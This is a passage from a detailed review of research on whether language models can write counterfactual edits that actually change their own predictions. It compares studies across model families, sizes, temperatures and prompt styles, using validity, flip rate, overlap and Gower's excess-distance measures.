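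The maths results would look very different if measured by flip rate. Llama's answer to the jelly-bean problem changed from 16 to 26, which counts as a flip. But almost any change to a number in a maths problem should change the answer, so a high flip rate would show very little. Validity is therefore the right measure for maths, even though it is strict.

### When the earlier conversation stays in view

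The next table shows the percentage of changed inputs that led to the target label when Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the original question and the request for a changed input in the model's context.

| Task | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 24B | Gemma 9B | Gemma 27B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32 | 86 | 82 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 54 |
| Decisions about people | 9 | 77 | 73 | 90 | 50 | 67 | 66 |
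| Financial tweets | 35 | 71 | 94 | 100 | 97 | 92 | 96 |
| Sentence pairs | 45 | 69 | 86 | 98 | 91 | 29 | 95 |
| Census records | 19 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| School maths | 17 | 61 | 52 | 86 | 21 | 85 | 54 |

Agreement rose in 25 of the 42 combinations of model and task, fell in 13 and stayed the same in four. It changed most on maths, where every model improved. Mistral 24B went from 0% to 86% and Gemma 2 27B from 6% to 85%. Some falls were also large, with DeepSeek-R1 32B dropping from 92% to 54% on film reviews and Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 35% on financial tweets.

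The researchers found this surprising. They say the earlier conversation should be irrelevant, and take the maths results to mean that it affects the models' mathematical reasoning. A simpler explanation is that a model that can still read the target can reply "25" without doing any arithmetic. Madsen and colleagues insisted on a new conversation for this reason.

Copying the target seems a more likely cause of most of the rise than better arithmetic. Seeing that the original problem came to 16 might also help the model solve the new one, because it only has to work out what one more pound of jelly beans adds. But more accurate answers could explain the rise only if most of the revised problems really did come to their targets, and Llama's comes to 22, which misses its target. Gemma 2 27B would have to have written correct problems about 85% of the time and then solved fewer than one in ten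 of them in a fresh context. That seems unlikely, though not impossible without written working. A researcher could test for copying by leaving the conversation in view, replacing the target in it with a false one, and checking whether the model gives the false number.

Seeing the target should only raise agreement, so the falls in agreement need a different explanation. The conversation also shows the model's first decision, which the model may tend to repeat. On decisions about people, five of the seven models agreed with their own counterfactuals less often when they could see the earlier conversation. In this task, the changed input describes what looks like the same applicant with a few details altered, which may make a repeated decision more likely. Llama 3.1 8B reached the target for only 9% of its edits to these descriptions.

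So the conversation probably pushes the model both towards the target and back towards its first answer. Which effect is stronger seems to depend partly on the model family. Agreement for both Llama models rose on census records and maths but fell on the other four tasks, while for Mistral 24B it rose on all six. Model family doesn't explain all the variation, since agreement for DeepSeek-R1 32B fell sharply on film reviews but rose from 77% to 96% on financial tweets, even though both tasks involve judging tone.

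The maths task may have produced no falls simply because scores started so low. A model that scores 6% in a fresh context can't drop by much. On film reviews, Gemma 2 27B was already at 99%, so it had almost no room to rise.

These results matter for ordinary chatbot use because people rarely open a new conversation to check an explanation. If someone asked Mistral 24B to revise a maths problem and then solve the new version in the same chat, it would reach the intended answer 86% of the time. In a fresh context, it practically never did. On census records, the same model would appear to be right 99% of the time, when the true figure was 53%. With Llama 3.1 8B on financial tweets, checking in the same chat would instead make the explanations look worse than they were.

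### Do failed rewritings differ in length?

Other researchers had found that a model's false statements can differ statistically from its true ones. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues therefore checked whether invalid rewritings differ from valid ones in something as simple as length. For each model and task, they compared the average length of the valid texts with that of the invalid ones:

difference = |L(valid) − L(invalid)| ÷ max(L(valid), L(invalid)) × 100

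If valid rewritings average 40 words and invalid ones 50, the difference is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

In a fresh context, the differences in length were below 10% for about half of the combinations of model and task. On sentence pairs they never exceeded 13%, so length would be almost no help there. On film reviews the difference was zero for Gemma 2 27B, 48% for Llama 3.1 8B, 61% for Llama 3.1 70B and 81% for Mistral 7B. At 81%, one group of Mistral's texts was about five times as long as the other.

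Some of the largest values look unreliable. A difference of 100% requires one of the two average lengths to be practically zero, which is impossible for a group of real texts. Mistral 24B has a difference of 100% on maths, where it had no valid rewritings, so the value probably comes from comparing the invalid texts with an empty group. Llama 3.1 70B on census records and Mistral 7B on maths also have differences of 100%, but their validity figures imply that neither group was empty, and the preprint does not explain these two values.

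The measure also doesn't record direction, so it can't show whether the failures were too long or too short. Both are plausible, because a very short edit may leave too much of the original evidence in place, and a very long one may include the model's own commentary, as in one of Madsen and colleagues' examples with Llama 2 70B.

For DeepSeek-R1 32B on film reviews, the difference in length between valid and invalid texts was 84% with the earlier conversation in view and 26% in a fresh context. With the conversation in view, the two groups were roughly equal in number, and the texts in one were about six times as long as those in the other. The longer rewritings may have contained enough new evidence to outweigh the earlier verdict, which was still in the model's context. That explanation would be wrong if the shorter texts were the valid ones.

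Length is of little use for catching bad explanations, because re-prediction tests the explanation directly and takes only one more request to the model. Length is more useful as a hint about what goes wrong. Another possible hint comes from Zafar, who reported that a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can indicate how well it will do on counterfactuals. The model may have some internal information about whether its edit will work and not use it. But hidden states can also reflect how hard a problem is, so if models fail more often on hard problems, the same pattern would appear without any self-knowledge.

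## How success varies with model family, size, temperature and prompt

The task accounts for much of the variation in the seven-model study, but the models also differed a great deal on the same task, and it is hard to say why because they differ in so many ways at once. Kalyvas and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in September 2026 by testing ten models from only two families, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. All ten models came out in 2024 and have between 1 and 72 billion weights.

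### Size in the Llama and Qwen families

The models did two tasks at a temperature of zero. They classified whole film reviews as positive or negative, and they answered yes or no to whether a given statement follows from a short text. Each task has two possible answers, so the flip rate equals validity. The table gives flip rates for a direct request, which states the current label and asks for a minimal edit that would produce the other label.

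| Model | Film reviews | Sentence inference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3B | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 8B | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 70B | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 3B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 14B | 81% | 84% |
| Qwen 32B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 94% |

The researchers also tried two other kinds of request, bringing the total to 60 results. Across these, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher flip rate than a smaller one. In a regression that controlled for task, family and type of request, each doubling of size added about 12 percentage points to the flip rate (95% confidence interval 9 to 15).

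That slope can't continue indefinitely, because a flip rate can't exceed 100%. Qwen 72B already reached 94% on film reviews, so another 12 points would take it to 106%. The gains had nearly stopped by then. Moving from Qwen 32B to 72B, slightly more than one doubling, raised the flip rate by 2 points on film reviews and lowered it by 1 on sentence inference. At that slope, moving from Llama 8B to 70B, just over three doublings, would add about 37 points, but the actual gain was 22 points on sentence inference and less than 3 on film reviews.

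Kalyvas and colleagues also fitted a curve that cannot rise above 100%. On this curve, each doubling of model size doubles the odds of success (the number of successes per failure). A model that succeeds 50% of the time would reach 67% after one doubling, 80% after two and 89% after three. This shape is more believable, but Llama's film results don't follow it closely either, because nearly all of the improvement came between 1B and 8B.

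The 60 results come from only ten models, and the researchers call the analysis descriptive. Models in the same family can also differ in more than size. For instance, the two smallest Llama models belong to a later release than the other two.

The lowest scores may reflect how a model classifies text rather than how well it explains its predictions. Llama 1B changed about half the text of the average film review, yet its verdict changed only 3% of the time. Its edits may have kept the original tone, or it may call almost every review positive, in which case its verdict would rarely change however well it edited. Giving the edited reviews to a more reliable classifier would show which happened.

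### Overlap with evidence that people marked

Kalyvas and colleagues also checked whether the models changed the parts of a text that people consider important. Human annotators had already marked the passages that supported the correct label. The researchers lined up each original with its edited version, listed every replacement, deletion and insertion, and calculated:

overlap = edits inside marked passages ÷ all edits

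If six of a model's ten edits fell inside marked passages, the overlap would be 0.6. The measure doesn't penalise a model for leaving marked passages unchanged, because a minimal edit shouldn't have to change all the evidence.

Overlap correlated with model size (0.78) and rose by about 3 percentage points with each doubling. On film reviews, averaged over the three kinds of request, it rose from 0.33 for Llama 1B to 0.50 for Llama 70B, and from 0.30 for Qwen 1.5B to 0.58 for Qwen 72B. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B both scored about 0.5 on sentence inference. A model that edited at random would score roughly the share of the text that people had marked, so a score of 0.5 is more impressive when the marked passages are a small part of the text.

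The researchers conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. That may be right, but the same numbers would appear if larger models read and edited more like people do. The correlation also compares models with one another, so it doesn't show that any one model's successful edits overlapped more with the marked passages than its failed edits did.

Size correlated much less with how close the edits stayed to the original text (0.32). Kalyvas and colleagues take the high closeness scores as support for minimality, but only in the sense that the models made local edits instead of broad rewrites. A text can also stay close to the original because the model changed too little to cause a flip. With direct requests on sentence inference, Llama 3B had the highest closeness of the ten models, at 0.83, and the lowest flip rate.

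High closeness also doesn't make a successful edit minimal. Llama 70B averaged 0.88 on film reviews. In a 700-word review, that would allow changes equivalent to about 80 words, when perhaps five would have been enough. Researchers could roughly estimate the excess by undoing a model's edits one at a time and repeating the re-prediction. If the model still predicts the new label without an edit, that edit wasn't necessary.

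### Family differences in the seven-model study

In a preprint, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report that smaller models did better, which seems to contradict Kalyvas and colleagues. However, in the preprint's first table, the larger model has the higher validity in 12 of the 18 possible comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. The smaller model has the higher validity in five, and one is a tie. The averages below give each of the six tasks equal weight.

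| Family | Larger ahead | Smaller ahead | Tied | Average validity, smaller | Average validity, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 6 | 0 | 0 | 35% | 73% |
| Mistral (7B, 24B) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 64% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 (9B, 27B) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 52% | 65% |

Only the Llama models clearly improve with size. The larger Mistral model did much better than the smaller one on sentence pairs but worse on census records, and their overall results were almost equal.

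Gemma's apparent benefit from larger size depends on the census records, where the 27B model scored 100% and the 9B model wrote almost nothing that could be tested. Without that task, the 9B model leads by 63% to 57%, mainly because the 27B model did very badly on sentence pairs. The 27B model is probably still the better choice, because the 9B model so often failed to produce a usable text.

Differences in model size may partly explain why these results differ from those of the ten-model study. Much of the improvement that Kalyvas and colleagues found was among models below 8B, and the smaller model in every pair here is at least 7B. In both studies, Llama improved on most tasks between 8B and 70B, but going from 7B to 24B may make little difference on tasks that the smaller model already does well.

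Family can matter more than size. Mistral 7B averaged 64%, nearly twice the score of Llama 8B and almost the same as Gemma 27B. In the study by Kalyvas and colleagues, Qwen 1.5B scored 53% on sentence inference, while Llama 3B, which is twice as large, scored 21%. But on film reviews, Llama 3B scored 44% and Qwen 3B scored 22%. So no family has a general advantage, and results for one family don't reliably predict results for another. Madsen and colleagues had already found that Falcon was an exception to the size trend.

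DeepSeek-R1 32B, the only reasoning model of the seven, averaged 60%. It didn't come first on any task and ranked fifth on four of the six, including maths and census records. The study doesn't include the same model without reasoning training, so it can't show whether that training helped.

Mayne and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B with a 70B DeepSeek-R1 model that DeepSeek had built from it, using small tables of data. When they asked the models to change an input by any amount, Llama's edits worked every time on all three datasets, and DeepSeek-R1's worked between 78% and 93% of the time. But on two of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1's valid edits exceeded the necessary change by less than Llama's did. DeepSeek-R1 may have been making riskier edits, so its lower validity isn't purely a disadvantage. Across all seven models tested, they found no clear relationship between general ability and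 performance on the task.

### Free-text explanations in 75 models

The broadest evidence on size comes from *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), which tested 75 models from 13 families on a different kind of explanation. The models explained their answers in ordinary sentences, and the researchers rather than the models changed the input. They inserted an adjective or adverb, asked the question again in a fresh context, and checked whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. Faithful explanations should mention words that changed the answer more often than words that didn't.

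In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone with a green bag entered "the building". It gave a 99.8% probability that the text neither supported nor contradicted the statement "An older man is outdoors". When the researchers added "greyish" before "building", it gave a 93.8% probability that the statement followed from the text. Its explanation mentioned that the man was sweeping the ground, but not the added word.

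Longer explanations mention more words, whether or not those words matter, so the researchers asked the instruction-tuned models (those trained to follow requests) for explanations of several lengths. They then measured how well a mention distinguished words that mattered from words that didn't, on a scale from 0.5 (no information) to 1 (perfect separation). Larger models scored higher within each family, and scores rose with task accuracy.

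This makes it less likely that the size trend is specific to Llama and Qwen. But mentioning a word that someone else inserted is easier than designing a change, which also requires predicting how much change will be enough. Siegel and colleagues also warn that they used common-sense tasks, where the explanation people find most plausible is likely to be the true one. A model that got better at human-like reasoning would then seem better at describing itself. The overlap scores of Kalyvas and colleagues have the same ambiguity.

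The trend may also weaken among the strongest models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations helped other models predict its answers. The benefit grew steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models. The paper suggests that the link with size no longer holds beyond a modest level of capability.

### Models released in 2026

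There appears to be no published test in which a model released in 2026 wrote a changed input to explain its own decision and then judged that input in a fresh context. Among the direct tests, Mayne and colleagues used the most recent models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, all from the first half of 2025.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models each tried to alter 150 clinical questions so that the answer would change to a specified alternative. Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25%) were valid. In 57% of the failures, the model made a plausible change that didn't move the answer across the required clinical boundary. In another 26%, the change was larger than necessary. Under this report's definition, an oversized change is still valid if it produces the target answer. If all the oversized changes did so, the rate would be about 45%. The score also depends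 on knowledge of clinical boundaries, so it doesn't measure the models' self-knowledge alone.

The other study, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), includes a 2026 model, Qwen 3.5 397B, but a separate model wrote the edits. The models being studied only had to predict whether an edit would change their behaviour.

The older results may not hold for current models. Newer models would probably do much better on the school maths problems, because the older ones made many arithmetic errors. Models already had little room to improve on film reviews in 2024. Census records would be a better task to repeat, because arithmetic errors can't explain most of the failures there.

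### Temperature

A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours the highest scores. If word i has the score zᵢ, the probability of choosing it is:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

This is called the softmax function. The sum on the right runs over all possible words, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A lower temperature magnifies the differences between scores and makes the highest-scoring word more likely. At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the word with the highest score.

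Suppose that a model has two labels to choose from and picks one of them 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. Two independent runs on the same text will agree with a probability of

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

So two runs will disagree 48% of the time on the same text, and in a test of counterfactuals, an edit that made no difference would have a flip rate of 48%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model would pick the leading label 69% of the time, and two runs would agree 57% of the time. At 0.1, the setting that Madsen and colleagues used, it would pick that label 98% of the time.

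The problem mostly affects borderline decisions. If the model picks one label 99% of the time, two runs will disagree only about 2% of the time. A simple control is to run the unedited text twice and see how often the decision changes.

Setting the temperature to zero largely removes these accidental flips, which is why Siegel and colleagues used it. But it also hides how close a decision was, because the model outputs a label with a probability of 51% as reliably as one with 99%. An edit that lowers the original label's probability from 51% to 49% would count as a complete success at temperature zero, but a user running the same model at a higher temperature would hardly notice a difference. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for this randomness and not treat a single run as definitive. By running the model several times on each text, researchers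 could report how far an edit moved the probability of the target label.

Temperature has made little difference to overall scores. Mayne and colleagues found this in their own experiments, and they describe the results of Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, who compared temperatures of 0 and 0.5, as consistent with theirs.

Mayne and colleagues compared temperatures of 0 and 1.0 on three small datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease. They asked models for counterfactuals with no limit on the size of the change, and separately for the smallest change that would work. OpenAI's o3 always runs at a temperature of 1, so the comparison covers the other six models. At the higher temperature, average validity was about 1.4 points lower when the size of the change was unlimited and about 0.3 points higher when models were asked for the smallest change.

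Some individual results moved much more. The validity of DeepSeek-R1 32B on house prices fell from 92% to 78% when there was no limit on the change. Gemma 2 27B fell from 50% to 37% on incomes when asked for the smallest change. When there was no limit, validity moved by less than half a point for each of the four models without reasoning training.

A further experiment suggests why the averages were so stable. Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 50 versions of the question about incomes, then gave them to Llama 3.3 70B at a temperature of 1.0. The model's decisions were consistent except in a narrow band around the decision boundary. Of the edits that had failed in the original test, 91.4% failed under all 50 versions. Most of the failed edits had therefore fallen so far short of the boundary that chance variation in the model's decisions would not have made them succeed.

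Which edits succeed could change even if the average success rate stays stable, and the repeated attempts that Randl and colleagues recommend depend on such changes. Anyone using their method could generate the candidates at a high temperature but repeat the prediction at a low one, so that an edit doesn't pass by chance.

### Direct, same-conversation and rationale-based requests

In the direct request they used for film reviews, Kalyvas and colleagues told the model that the review "was classified as" negative, for example, and asked for an edit that would lead "the classifier" to predict positive. They didn't mention that the model was the classifier.

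In the second version, the model receives the request in the same conversation as its first decision, so it can see that the decision was its own. It still makes the re-prediction outside that conversation, unlike in the test where Dehghanighobadi and colleagues left the conversation in view.

The third version uses rationale-based prompting. In the researchers' example, a review says "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The model first lists "dull", "predictable", "failed" and "engage" as the words behind its verdict. It must then change as few words as possible, all from that list. The revised review says the movie was "engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience".

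The table shows how much the flip rate changed from the direct request, in percentage points.

| Model | Film reviews: same conversation | Film reviews: rationale | Sentence inference: same conversation | Sentence inference: rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | +3.0 | +0.5 | +3.7 | −11.6 |
| Llama 3B | +4.0 | +2.5 | +4.1 | +4.1 |
| Llama 8B | +16.6 | +13.6 | −3.6 | −0.5 |
| Llama 70B | +13.6 | +7.0 | +3.7 | +0.1 |
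| Qwen 1.5B | −7.6 | −5.0 | −6.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen 3B | +6.5 | +7.0 | +10.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen 7B | +10.6 | +16.1 | +7.1 | +5.4 |
| Qwen 14B | +5.0 | −7.0 | +7.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 32B | +1.5 | −9.6 | +1.4 | −4.4 |
| Qwen 72B | −9.1 | −11.1 | +1.5 | −1.7 |

Keeping the first decision visible to the model raised the flip rate in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Across all 20, the rate rose by an average of 3.6 points, possibly because the model could now tell whose decision it had to change. The experiment can't confirm this, because the conversation also showed the model the exact question it would face in re-prediction, which might have helped just as much.

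In Kalyvas and colleagues' results, the flip rate was higher with rationales than with the direct request in 11 of the 20 combinations, and slightly higher on average. They write that rationales lowered the rate, but the statement in their abstract, that rationales did not consistently improve it, is more accurate. The falls were concentrated in the three largest Qwen models, which did worse with rationales on both tasks.

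Rationales had a much more consistent effect on which words the models changed. Overlap with the evidence people had marked rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, including all nine in which the flip rate fell. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, overlap rose from 0.43 to 0.60 and closeness from 0.74 to 0.90, while the flip rate fell from 92% to 82%. Someone judging these explanations by reading them would probably have preferred the new ones, although more of them were wrong about what the model would do.

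The researchers suspect that such edits reflect the structure of the prompt more than whatever drives the model's decision. A simpler possibility is that a long negative review contains many signs of the writer's opinion, and a model allowed to change only the words on a short list leaves the others in place. The listed words may have mattered to the decision without being enough to reverse it. This would explain why the large Qwen models changed less text and failed more often. It doesn't explain Llama 8B, whose success rate on film reviews rose from 80% to 94% when it used rationales, even though it also changed less text.

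Wording alone seems to matter less than these changes in procedure. Mayne and colleagues had o3 write 20 versions of each of their two requests and tried them on Llama 3.3 70B with the house price data. The results varied only slightly, and Madsen and colleagues had found much the same with six wordings on Llama 2 70B. But asking for the smallest change that would alter the answer sharply reduced validity for all seven models.

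## Tests in which every possible input can be checked

Mayne and colleagues used tables so small that a model could judge every possible row. This let them look up the smallest change that would have altered each decision and compare it with the change the model proposed.

### Mapping all of a model's decisions

Each of the three tasks has two possible answers and a handful of features.

| Task | Question | Features | Possible cases |
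|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Does this person earn more than $50,000? | Age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels) | 1,920 |
| House prices | Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? | Floor area (20 sizes), bedrooms (1 to 5), bathrooms (1 to 4) and floors (1 to 4) | 1,600 |
| Heart disease | Does this patient have heart disease? | Age (11 values), sex, blood pressure (8 values) and cholesterol (11 values) | 1,936 |

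Each possible combination of input values is one case. In the income task, for example, 80 ages and 24 levels of education give 1,920 cases.

The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two DeepSeek-R1 models (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers turned each row of a table into a short description and asked each model to judge it. In the same conversation, they then asked the model to revise the row so that the model would have given the other answer.

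The request listed the values each feature could take, so the model had already judged every valid row it could propose. To check whether a revision worked, the researchers looked up the answer the model had given for that row in its own separate conversation, which amounts to re-prediction in a fresh context.

The researchers used two versions of the request. In one, they asked only for a revision that would change the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such revision, which should fall "just the other side of your internal decision boundary", and explained how to measure the size of a change.

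The map is less exact for o3 than for the other six models, which ran at a temperature of zero. Because o3 always runs at a temperature of 1, each entry in its map is a single sample. If o3 gave an unusual answer to one row by chance, the map would show a nearby change that seems to work but normally wouldn't.

### Gower's distance and excess distance

To measure the size of a change, Mayne and colleagues used Gower's distance, a measure from 1971 that puts different kinds of features on the same scale. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range, then averages over all the features:

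d(x, x′) = (1/p) × Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ rangeₖ

Here p is the number of features, and xₖ and x′ₖ are the original and revised values of feature k. Education levels count as steps on an ordered list, and a change of sex counts as a full range. The result runs from 0 for identical rows to 1 for rows at opposite extremes on every feature.

Suppose a model judges that a 25-year-old with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000. Asked for a revision that would change its answer, it makes the person 35 years old with a doctorate. Age has moved by 10 of a possible 79 years and education by 3 of a possible 23 steps, so the distance is

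(10/79 + 3/23) ÷ 2 = 0.129

Now suppose the map shows that the model would already have changed its answer for a 29-year-old with a bachelor's degree, and that no closer row would have done so. The smallest sufficient change was 4 years of age and no extra education:

(4/79 + 0/23) ÷ 2 = 0.025

The *excess distance* is the difference between the two, 0.103 before rounding. In general, if x* is the closest row that gets the target label, the excess distance is d(x, x′) − d(x, x*). An excess of zero means no smaller change would have worked.

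Mayne and colleagues averaged excess distance over valid revisions only. They also reported the exact match rate, the share of all cases in which the model found a smallest sufficient change.

### Large changes that nearly always worked

When the request set no limit on the size of the change, average validity was 97% on income, 96% on house prices and 98% on heart disease. The table gives each model's validity, followed by its average excess distance.

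| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99%, 0.15 | 100%, 0.32 | 100%, 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100%, 0.14 | 100%, 0.41 | 100%, 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 89%, 0.11 | 92%, 0.35 | 94%, 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 93%, 0.06 | 78%, 0.30 | 91%, 0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100%, 0.11 | 100%, 0.37 | 100%, 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99%, 0.15 | 100%, 0.38 | 100%, 0.34 |
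| o3 | 100%, 0.16 | 100%, 0.42 | 100%, 0.50 |

Every revision by o3 worked, but its average excess distances were 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50. On income, which has two features, an excess of 0.16 is like changing someone's age by 26 years more than necessary. On heart disease, which has four features, an excess of 0.50 is like unnecessarily moving two of them across their full ranges.

The models found a smallest sufficient change in 2.9% of cases on average, and almost all of those cases were in the income task. On the other two tasks, each model did so in less than 0.5% of cases.

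Models often chose the most extreme values available. When o3 had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it returned the largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. On heart disease, 34% of its revisions were at the maximum or minimum point. This strategy requires very little self-knowledge. A model that calls the largest house expensive and the smallest one cheap could score 100% validity by answering every request with one of those two rows, without being able to predict how it would judge the other 1,598.

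The income table has no equally safe extreme, because a 96-year-old with a doctorate isn't an obvious high earner. To raise someone's income, Llama 3.3 70B often chose an age between 30 and 50 and a bachelor's degree, a profile that is more typical of high earners than extreme. This may partly explain why the excess distances were smaller on income. Mayne and colleagues suggest another reason, that the table has only two features.

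One of DeepSeek-R1 70B's published reasoning traces (the working it writes before answering) shows how a model can arrive at a large change. The model had judged that a house of 8,000 square feet with one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors cost more than $1.5 million. It considered cutting the area to 500 square feet, rejected that as too extreme, and settled on 2,000. It then cut the bathrooms and floors to two each, for a total distance of 0.41. In the trace, the model never considers where its own verdict would change. It describes a house that most people would expect to be cheaper, which was enough to satisfy this request.

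### Small changes that usually failed

When models were asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity fell to 36% on income, 20% on house prices and 27% on heart disease. The third figure in each cell below is the exact match rate.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 50%, 0.015, 32% | 15%, 0.013, 10% | 32%, 0.010, 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15%, 0.031, 9% | 10%, 0.010, 7% | 25%, 0.011, 11% |
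| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 11%, 0.011, 4% | 13%, 0.006, 12% | 34%, 0.017, 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 10%, 0.012, 4% | 21%, 0.025, 13% | 25%, 0.007, 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67%, 0.020, 21% | 18%, 0.069, 10% | 23%, 0.071, 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52%, 0.026, 31% | 19%, 0.047, 11% | 19%, 0.005, 10% |
| o3 | 50%, 0.018, 26% | 40%, 0.015, 24% | 32%, 0.021, 18% |

The models usually erred by changing too little. Mayne and colleagues illustrate both this error and the opposite one with a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade and whose income the model predicts is below $50,000. When given no limit on the change, the model makes the person 35 with a bachelor's degree, which changes its prediction but is a much larger edit than needed. When asked for the smallest change, it only lowers the age to 55, and its prediction stays the same.

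The exact match rate rose to 14.9% on average. Average validity across the three tasks was about 28%, so slightly more than half of the revisions that worked were as small as possible. A model without precise knowledge of the boundary could still produce both this result and the tiny excess distances. For example, a model might always change a person's age by one year. For someone whose smallest sufficient change is one year, the revision would be valid with an excess of zero. For everyone else it would fail, and failures don't count towards excess distance. This model would have an average excess distance of zero and very low validity.

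Mayne and colleagues explain their results in much the same way, saying that small changes succeed when the original case happens to be near the boundary. The excess distances in the first table therefore cover nearly all cases, while those in the second cover mainly cases where a small change was enough. A fairer comparison would use only the cases in which both of a model's revisions worked. It would also help to know how often a fixed one-step change succeeds, because only results above that rate would be evidence that a model can locate its boundary.

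The researchers call this pattern a trade-off between validity and minimality. The term fits what a user experiences, since asking for a smaller change makes the change less likely to work. But a model that could accurately predict its own decision boundary could satisfy both every time, because the map always contains a smallest change that works. The experiment also tested only two kinds of request. Asking for a fairly small change with some room for error might produce results between those in the two tables, and for many purposes that would be a better explanation than either.

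Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. The three reasoning models had the highest exact match rates on both house prices and heart disease, though sometimes by less than a percentage point. On income, the two DeepSeek models had the lowest rates of all seven models, and Gemma 2 27B, one of the smallest, did best.

### Distances, wording and unstable decisions

A model could fail this test for reasons that have little to do with self-knowledge, and Mayne and colleagues checked several of them.

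The result might depend on Gower's distance, so the researchers tried three other measures with Llama 3.3 70B. Two scaled each feature by its spread in the data, as Wachter and colleagues had done. The third compared the meanings of the two descriptions, as represented by a separate language model. With all three, validity was 100% when there was no limit on the change and 12% to 13% when the model was asked for the smallest change. The table of these results is labelled as house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance match Llama's results on income, so it's unclear which task some of the numbers describe. The conclusion is the same for either task because validity drops so much under every measure.

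Rewording the requests and changing the temperature didn't remove the trade-off either.

Another possibility is that the models had no stable boundary. Across 50 rewordings of the income question, about nine in ten of Llama 3.3 70B's failed revisions failed every time, which is evidence against this explanation for that model. The check covered only one model, on the table with the fewest features, so it doesn't rule out less stable boundaries elsewhere. But the instability would have to be severe to reduce validity from near 100% to near 20%.

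Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the models could compare distances. They gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest by Gower's distance, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Over 1,000 trials, the four models without reasoning scored between 58% and 72%, DeepSeek-R1 32B and 70B scored 99% and almost 100%, and o3 made no mistakes.

Poor arithmetic may therefore have held back the four weaker scorers, but it can't explain the failures of the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 32B nearly always identified the closest of four houses, yet only 13% of its smallest-change revisions on house prices worked. Arithmetic also seems the wrong explanation because the failed revisions mostly changed too little, whereas a model that can't compare distances might change more than necessary. To avoid changing too little, a model has to predict its own answer,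 and it can't do that by comparing distances.

### Reasoning without self-prediction

The researchers read 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B on house prices, looking for self-prediction. The model never explicitly tried to work out what it would itself answer in any of them. It relied on general statements, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often wrote as if the boundary belonged to another system that it couldn't examine.

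This evidence is only suggestive, because a reasoning trace may leave out much of what determines the answer. General beliefs about houses are also relevant to the model's own verdicts, since it presumably uses them when it judges a house. If it treats extra bathrooms as raising the price, it can correctly predict that adding them will push its own answer towards "above $1.5 million". But such beliefs don't provide the point at which the answer changes. The high validity of large changes and the low validity of small ones are what we would expect if the model can predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

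Mayne and colleagues then gave DeepSeek-R1 70B a six-step prompt that told it to predict its own answers. The model had to propose a revision, imagine seeing it in a new conversation and predict how it would answer. If the predicted answer was the target, it should try a smaller change, and otherwise a larger one. It had to consider at least five revisions and choose the smallest that it expected to work. They also warned the model that a separate copy of it would judge the result.

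The traces now contained predictions about the model's own answers, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, or about 30 more successes in 1,600 cases. The average excess distance rose slightly, from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed that many of the predictions were wrong, but they didn't measure how many.

One published trace gives an idea of what went wrong. The original house has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors, and the model had judged it to cost more than $1.5 million. The model compares four changes of a single step each and finds that cutting the area to 9,500 square feet is the smallest. Only then does it ask whether that would be enough, and it concludes that "based on my internal model" the house would probably fall below $1.5 million. It is hard to see why a house that was still almost the largest in the table would do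 so. (The answer at the end of the trace is a completely different house, identical to the answer in the other published trace, which looks like a copying error.)

In this trace, the model chose the smallest change first and then generated a reason to expect it to work. It never reached the step of the plan where it would enlarge the change after predicting a failure. It also did not divide its distances by four, though this didn't affect which change was smallest. If this trace is typical, the instruction to predict led the model to write a prediction but do little checking.

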